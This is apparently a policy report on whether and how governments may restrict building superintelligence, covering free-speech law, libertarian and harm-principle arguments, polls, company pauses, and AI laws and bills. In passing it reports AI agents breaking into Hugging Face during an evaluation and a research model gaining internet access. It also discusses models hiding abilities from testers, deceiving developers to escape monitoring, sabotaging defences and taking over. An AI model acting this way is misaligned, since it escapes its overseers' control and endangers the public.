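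Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights work only as instructions to a machine. That distinction isn't enough by itself, because nobody reads a music file either, and the government could hardly ban one for that reason. But a music file contains a song that somebody chose to record, while weights carry no particular message and can produce a sonnet or a phishing email depending on the request. Under the February ruling, a company would have to show a court what its weights communicate, which looks difficult.

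Lawyers disagree about whether AI safety laws raise a First Amendment problem. Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, called the free-speech case against SB 1047 "quite weak", a view all its contributors shared even though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

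Free speech protection is most contested for AI outputs. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two established doctrines. One is the right to receive information whatever its source, which applies whether or not a chatbot has rights of its own. The other is editorial control, which Barthold applies to companies' choices about training data and guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher take the middle position that the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a language model but gives the model no rights.

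Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The first judge to face the question, in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that a model's output is speech, and the parties then settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Lyons thinks many outputs deserve protection. The case for protection is easiest when a person uses a chatbot to write something. It is much harder for swarms of agents that choose their own targets and words, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that free-speech law has no worked-out answer for them.

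Even a clear victory for Barthold would not necessarily defeat a cap on training, because the government would be limiting the size of an industrial process, regardless of what the model later produced. Opponents could answer that burdening the tools of speech can also violate the First Amendment, citing the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A cap that singled out language models would be more vulnerable to this argument than one that covered all large training runs.

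The publication rule in the five-person example is far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher classify government secrecy for AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a measure that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume such measures are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which is hard to do when the threat is that someone else might one day use the idea to build a misaligned system.

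### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. The idea is that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the government should deal with problems as they appear unless it can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

The argument against restrictions starts from the fact that nobody can foresee what people will do with a new tool. Barkley and Chinault mention a bakery owner in Japan whose attempt to fix a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients, because software that could tell pastries apart turned out to be adaptable to cells. No licensing officer reviewing the pastry scanner would have foreseen that use. Officials also have a stronger incentive to block than to approve. The public will blame them if they approve something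 that kills people, but the people a blocked cure would have saved never find out.

Libertarians would let the state punish AI developers for fraud, sabotage and negligence, but they object to punishing people who have hurt no one. Del Schlangen makes this complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Tighter definitions would address some of these problems, but not the objection to banning a capability before anyone has misused it.

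Pettit's account strengthens the libertarian case. An office that can veto any project has power over every developer, including those it approves. Large companies can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to deal with it, while a start-up may fail while waiting for approval. A defender of permissionless innovation can therefore appeal to non-domination as well as negative liberty, without claiming that making money is a sacred right.

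The usual reply is that no one has a right to impose grave risk on others. Most libertarians would let a neighbour keep a chemistry set but not a bomb. If a training run has a real chance of killing or disempowering everyone, the company is imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. Dealing with problems as they appear works only if people are still able to do so.

Because Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, the two sides are closer in principle than they seem, and differ mainly over who has the burden of proof. Permissionless innovation requires the government to show that a system is dangerous, while licensing requires the developer to show that it is safe. While alignment remains unsolved, neither the government nor the developer can show very much, so whichever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

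The reply also doesn't justify every restriction equally. If the danger is real, it gives a strong reason to restrict the company's very large training run, but only a weak reason to restrict a hobbyist whose card would need 160 years to reach the cap. The case for restricting the academic depends on how much the new method would help someone else build a dangerous system, which the academic may be no better able to judge than the government.

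## The argument that protecting freedom justifies restriction

People who want to restrict AI usually argue from safety, but they can also argue from freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that it couldn't control, everyone else might end up dead or permanently powerless, and would lose the very freedoms that critics of a ban want to protect. The argument runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligence now would put everyone at serious risk.
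2. Those people have not consented to the risk.
3. The loss could not be undone.
4. Liberty does not include a right to impose such a risk on others.
5. No milder measure would be enough.

Governments may therefore restrict the building of superintelligence, and would do so for the sake of freedom.

Laws commonly restrict freedom in order to protect it. Laws against kidnapping, for example, restrict kidnappers so that everyone else can move about, and Immanuel Kant defended such coercion as the "hindering of a hindrance to freedom". But unlike a kidnapper, an AI company might not harm anyone.

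### Harm and the risk of harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Risk makes this harm principle hard to apply. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so the principle would protect almost no liberty if it treated every risk as harm. But if only actual harm counted, the police couldn't stop a drunk driver until they hit someone. Mill placed conduct outside the "province of liberty" if it carried a "definite risk of damage", but he didn't explain how large or well established such a risk had to be.

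Mill opposed banning poison because it has innocent uses, and preferred warning labels and a register of who bought it and why. A chatbot that might help a terrorist is rather like Mill's poison, because a person still has to decide to use it for harm, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence could do harm without any criminal user. Protecting freedom is therefore a stronger argument for restriction when the danger is misalignment than when it is misuse.

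Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) replaced Mill's threshold with a sliding scale. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a prohibition, and the more valuable the activity, the more risk people may reasonably run. This scale is hard to apply to superintelligence because both the possible harm and the possible benefit are enormous.

The libertarian Robert Nozick admitted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that it is hard to specify within a theory of rights how probable a harm must be to violate someone's rights. He would let society forbid some risky acts if it compensates people who lose an ordinary and important part of life, such as epileptics barred from driving. Building superintelligence is not an ordinary part of life, so under Nozick's rule society would probably owe AI companies little for forbidding it.

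Societies already accept some risks that nobody agreed to. Driving kills roughly 40,000 Americans a year, about 1 in 8,500, including thousands of pedestrians. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that this may be fair because drivers impose similar risks on each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Flying passes this test easily, since passengers choose it, few people on the ground die, and American regulators expect any one kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

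Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor's neighbours may never have chosen to live with it. The American benchmark for a large early release of radiation is about once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. Scher and colleagues point out that societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, and millions of times less deadly. Their "hundreds" is about right, since a 10% risk spread over 20 years is about 1 in 200 a year, or 500 times the nuclear benchmark. But AI forecasters have nothing comparable to the pumps and valves that nuclear engineers can test to calculate their figure.

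In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson from nuclear power. Nuclear accidents do most of their damage locally, so countries had a reason to be careful and never raced to build unsafe reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI accidents to be mostly local too, giving countries the same reason for care. That may be true of a faulty AI system in a hospital, but a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would endanger every other country.

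Building superintelligence currently does badly on Fletcher's and Hansson's tests. A few companies would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom impose no comparable risk in return, and nothing guarantees those people a share of the benefits. If the danger is as serious as the first premise claims, it is hard to see how liberty could include a right to create it.

### Acting on disputed probabilities

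Estimates of the danger vary too widely for a government to trust a cost-benefit calculation based on one, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't attempt such a calculation. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They want governments to fund similar research on AI and to monitor AI failures. But watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas AI research adds to the danger if developers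 find out whether superintelligence is controllable by building ever more capable systems. Researchers can still learn a good deal from existing models, and a pause would give them time to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious objection is that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the belief that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic, but many also reject the belief that it would be safe, and companies that build it act on this second belief at other people's risk. A liberal presumption against coercion favours the companies only if their liberty includes building superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

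The precautionary principle is meant for decisions like this. In the mild version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions forbid everything, including the precautions, because precautions carry risks too. For instance, a ban on AI might delay a cure for a disease.

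In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, which he adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided that:

- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above what that option guarantees
- the other options could end unacceptably.

Superintelligence meets the first condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates helps to show this. The second is doubtful, especially for someone with a disease that AI might cure. The third is plausible, but the rule supports a restriction only if the restriction couldn't end just as badly. Gardiner's rule therefore justifies a modest restriction more easily than a worldwide halt that needs heavy enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

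### Consent

Nobody has asked the world's population whether companies should build superintelligence. Someone who pays for a chatbot consents to the terms of that chatbot, and can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of a neighbour who has never used one. One could still argue that people have consented by electing governments that allow AI products.

Elections come closer to consent, because voters authorise a legislature to accept some risks for them. A legislature can approve a nuclear power station without every resident's signature, and it could in principle approve superintelligence in the same way. But failing to pass a law on superintelligence doesn't authorise it, and American voters can't consent on behalf of Brazilians.

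Recent polls suggest that many Americans would refuse if asked. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. In that survey, 64% of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

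A ban has less support than readers might infer from these numbers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Independent safety standards were far more popular, with 86% in favour even if they slowed development.

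By contrast, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll showing majority support for the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the article on 10 September, nearly two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so the respondents must have been judging a description of it.

The polls also complicate the argument. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%), although the argument from freedom better supports restricting the agents. And 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. Many people who want protection therefore doubt the politicians who would provide it.

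If everyone's consent were required, a single objector could stop any power station or airport. The same rule would block an AI ban, since plenty of people would not consent to one. A fair public decision is a more reasonable standard. The 2025 statement against superintelligence set a similar standard. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the prohibition should last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

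### What could not be undone

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, wars and economic collapse, but could not recover if AI systems permanently disempowered it. This difference matters because governments normally learn by making and fixing mistakes. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping other options open has a value of its own. A society that delays building superintelligence can still build it later, but may be unable to undo that choice once made.

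Mill made a related exception to his defence of free choice. He would not have let people sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would give up all their later freedom. By the same reasoning, even a fair vote to put AI permanently in charge would be suspect, because the voters would give up every later vote.

Stopping AI development also causes irreversible losses. Some patients would die waiting for treatments, and Scher and colleagues' halt could last for decades. Humanity as a whole would mostly suffer a delay, as long as someone could lift the restriction. Scher and colleagues' agreement is meant to end when certain conditions hold, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research. If researchers never met those conditions, or officials never admitted that they had, the delay would become permanent. So the harder a restriction is to lift, the less the argument from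 irreversibility supports it.

The argument also fits a sudden takeover better than gradual disempowerment. A company that replaces one manager with an AI does almost no harm and can rehire the manager next year. It would take thousands of such decisions to leave people without influence. Feinberg called harms that build up this way accumulative harms, and pollution is the usual example. Governments limit pollution, but a ban on superintelligence might do nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, because less capable AI could replace most workers.

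### Resilience instead of restriction

Someone could accept the argument so far and still prefer a milder remedy than a ban. Newspapers and magazines published both positions in September 2026. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act instead of waiting for another warning shot, while Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommended regulation and security.

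Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out one alternative in detail. They want governments to reject nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or prohibiting open-weight models. They want governments to invest instead in resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm.

A model that writes persuasive emails can't distinguish a marketer from someone running a phishing scam, so a restriction on the model will either block honest work or let the fraud through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials also helps against biological weapons whether or not the attacker used AI.

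The two computer scientists also write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Still, in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

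They argue that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier would fail, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more. They also expect nonproliferation to concentrate AI in a few companies, so one flaw in a popular model would expose everyone who uses it.

Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions, which act on anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A ban on superintelligence would act on anticipated harm. But if Congress passed the ban, it would go through normal lawmaking, and if the danger is misalignment, the company that builds the system is the responsible party. By these criteria, such a ban is less extraordinary than an emergency order against open-weight models that criminals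 might misuse.

They acknowledge that some resilience policies, such as encouraging open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared, so they recommend these cautiously. They also admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, and warn that without heavy investment officials will have to resort to harsher and less effective measures. Mild measures aren't enough if nobody carries them out, but the same is true of the worldwide halt, for which Scher and colleagues see no political will yet.

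### Defensive acceleration

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for speeding up protective technologies. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means developing things like air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software faster than weapons, without giving more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports this largely for the sake of freedom. Buterin thinks democratic societies do best where people can easily defend themselves, and tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest where attack is easier.

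Buterin applied this to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

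Better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, telling people immediately when they are infected might cut it another 3-fold, and strengthening their immune systems another 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would die out or barely keep spreading. The defence would not have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

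These are rough guesses. Buterin names three preconditions: local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate information so completely that nobody prepares.

### Whether defence can keep up

Scher and colleagues support defensive technology but expect it to fall short. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to stop. Against other attacks, defences might work eventually but come too late. For example, AI might be able to break into critical computer systems before engineers have secured them all. Superintelligence might also create new kinds of weapon, and Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Their pessimism is reasonable if new weapons arrive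 quickly. But a successful attack need not destroy humanity, so it doesn't follow that resilience would fail to protect humanity from destruction.

Misalignment is a harder problem for the defenders because they would depend on AI to build their defences. Kokotajlo (2025) makes this objection in an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin wants each person to have an AI that is loyal to them, but in that ending of *AI 2027* nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If the most capable systems were all misaligned, they could sabotage the protective technologies or fail to invent the ones that mattered. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

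Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, was more hopeful in the same discussion. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed a very good idea, the company would have a reason to suspect the AI. But Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo thought the AI could get away with neglecting the best projects anyway, because people would disagree about which those were.

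Resilience looks most promising if many AI systems have similar abilities and at least some of them are trustworthy. It is much less promising if one misaligned system is far ahead, or if several systems cooperate against humans. Nobody knows which of these to expect, so the claim that no measure milder than restriction would be enough is unproven. The claim that defence alone would be enough has even less support, because it depends on alignment going reasonably well.

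Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of defensive technology, also accepts that some restriction may be necessary. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it down. His *d/acc* essay first proposes legal liability for AI harms. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

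A government that cares about freedom might also adopt a narrow rule now, before the milder measures have failed, to avoid a much broader one later. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is easier than containing it afterwards, and Scher and colleagues argue that controls on how people run such a model would be more invasive than controls on training it.

### How much restriction the argument supports

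Even if all five premises were true, Mill would have hesitated, because he thought that the prospect of harm to others permits society to interfere but doesn't always justify doing so. The interference may do more damage than it prevents.

The premises give governments a strong reason for some restriction on building superintelligence, but they don't determine whether it should be a licence, a cap on training, a pause or a worldwide ban. Two people could accept every premise and want very different laws because one thinks alignment needs two more years of work and the other thinks it needs fifty. A restriction serves freedom only if it leaves people freer than they would be without it, which depends partly on who enforces it and what powers they need.

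## Voluntary restraint and regulation short of a ban

The mildest restraint is the kind a company adopts by choice. Governments can go further by requiring developers to publish their safety plans or submit models for testing, by slowing AI progress, or by stopping the construction of data centres. None of these measures would outlaw superintelligence outright, so people who want a ban tend to call them too weak, while libertarians and some companies already find them too burdensome.

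### One company stopping alone

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first pause, announced on 18 August, to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work.

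The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses coerced nobody. Customers could keep using existing models, and rivals could keep training new ones. But OpenAI wrote the terms of both pauses and decided when to end them. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), so it has a reason to keep such pauses short.

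In the autumn, people who worry about AI argued over whether a careful company should stop for much longer, even if its rivals carry on. Scott Alexander opposed this in his essay "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which Alexander uses for the view that careful companies must stop, their employees should quit, and careful countries should restrict AI, whatever their competitors do.

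*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alexander's view that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the companies that care most about alignment staying ahead and using their lead to make superintelligence safe. If those companies stopped and their most worried employees left, he argues, less careful companies would build it instead.

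Mowshowitz accepts that the fallback matters and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but expects moderate versions of SURA to help even without a worldwide pause, partly because people who quit a leading laboratory and explain why get attention. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the fallback itself, arguing that anyone who believes they are the good guys can use the same argument to accelerate, so in practice it amounts to racing. Alexander answered that he does not want to race. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a pause that includes every government and his second is a pause among the most careful companies.

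The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, using a definition that suits its own teams. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

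This version loses much less if it fails, and there is some reason to think it might work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A company that stopped first would find out whether they meant it. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. It would also have to decide quickly. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a six-month pause might use up the company's whole lead over them.

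Companies can also make promises together. On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Until it does, a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation.

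### Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

The lightest laws let developers build what they like but require them to tell the public or the government about the dangers. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
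| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue over $500 million | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who checks | The state's emergency office and attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
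| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 forbids very little. A large developer must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It may not make misleading statements about those risks or punish employees who report them. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

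The European rules go further. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must also test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and protect the model from theft. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, a power that neither American law gives officials.

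The hobbyist and the academic from the earlier example would notice nothing under the two American laws, and a chatbot user would notice little under any of the three. The thresholds also leave out some capable models. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below all of them. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling 10-fold a year, a capability that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP today will take slightly more than 10²⁵ a year from now, which is close to Europe's threshold and well below California's.

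California's fine is also tiny for the companies it covers. Anthropic spent roughly $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million would pay for less than 15 minutes. The European penalty is much larger. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

People who fear a loss of control also complain that SB 53 requires companies to report too few incidents. Most of the reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report.

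Critics on the other side object mainly to the number of these laws, and less to what each one requires. A company that sells across the United States could eventually face fifty sets of forms and deadlines. Large companies can easily pay for that. The revenue threshold protects start-ups for now, though a legislature could lower it.

### Testing before release

In September 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make federal testing compulsory. It had one cosponsor from each party and was still in committee in June 2026. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for every AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a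 covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and publishing open weights would count as a release.

The testers would try to break each model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those real attackers use. They would also look for "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities. This makes the bill broader than SB 53 on the danger most relevant to this report.

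However, the summary mentions no score that a model has to reach, so a developer who cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly. The bill leaves that decision for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licences and would include proposals for monitoring hardware and cloud computing. The department would also have to work out options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

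Civil libertarians have good reason to worry about this bill even though it bans nothing. One department could demand the weights of every leading American model, and a spy who broke into that department might be able to steal them all. The seven-year limit helps, but a government that had already copied the weights would still have them after the programme ended.

People who want tighter limits complain that a scheming model could recognise the tests and behave well until its release. Testing at release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a rule that only governed releases would not have applied to them. Hawley's bill reduces this problem by also requiring developers to take part in testing once they have started a large training run, but its ban on non-compliant models applies to deployment.

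The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, is much milder. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), it would require large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for managing risks before they release new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's own standards would remain voluntary, and it would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Axios mentions no requirement for developers to get approval, so the draft is closer to SB 53 than to Hawley's bill. Even so, the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

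The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Companies would have one set of rules, which people who value competition might welcome. But California's voters would lose the power to demand stricter rules than Congress does, during three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.

### Slowing the pace

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

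Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

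Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may break competition law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, and he says that some forms of coordination will need the government's support.

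In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But his proposal would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

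The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime. Anthropic has voluntarily agreed to try a 14-day wait and to delay one pre-training run by six weeks.

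The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
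| Anthropic's 14 days' wait, if it continues | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

The six-week delay to one pre-training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are uncertain, and those for the legal wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement. But even if the true delays are twice as long, the longest falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

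Lifland therefore calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Short of that, it prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it is easier to judge how large a computing budget is than how safe a model is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

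Defenders of liberty have more to dislike here than in SB 53. If officials can block a model before anyone has used it, every developer needs their goodwill, as with the minister in the earlier example. Amodei's administrative process would let a company see the reasons for a decision and contest them, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Lifland, who supports the power, expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

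Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic, which is calling for a slower race, is currently winning. A speed limit could help it keep its lead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The two men would rather never build it than lose control of it. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

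The companies would need a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, measured after pre-training but before any later training. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so a lower figure is better.

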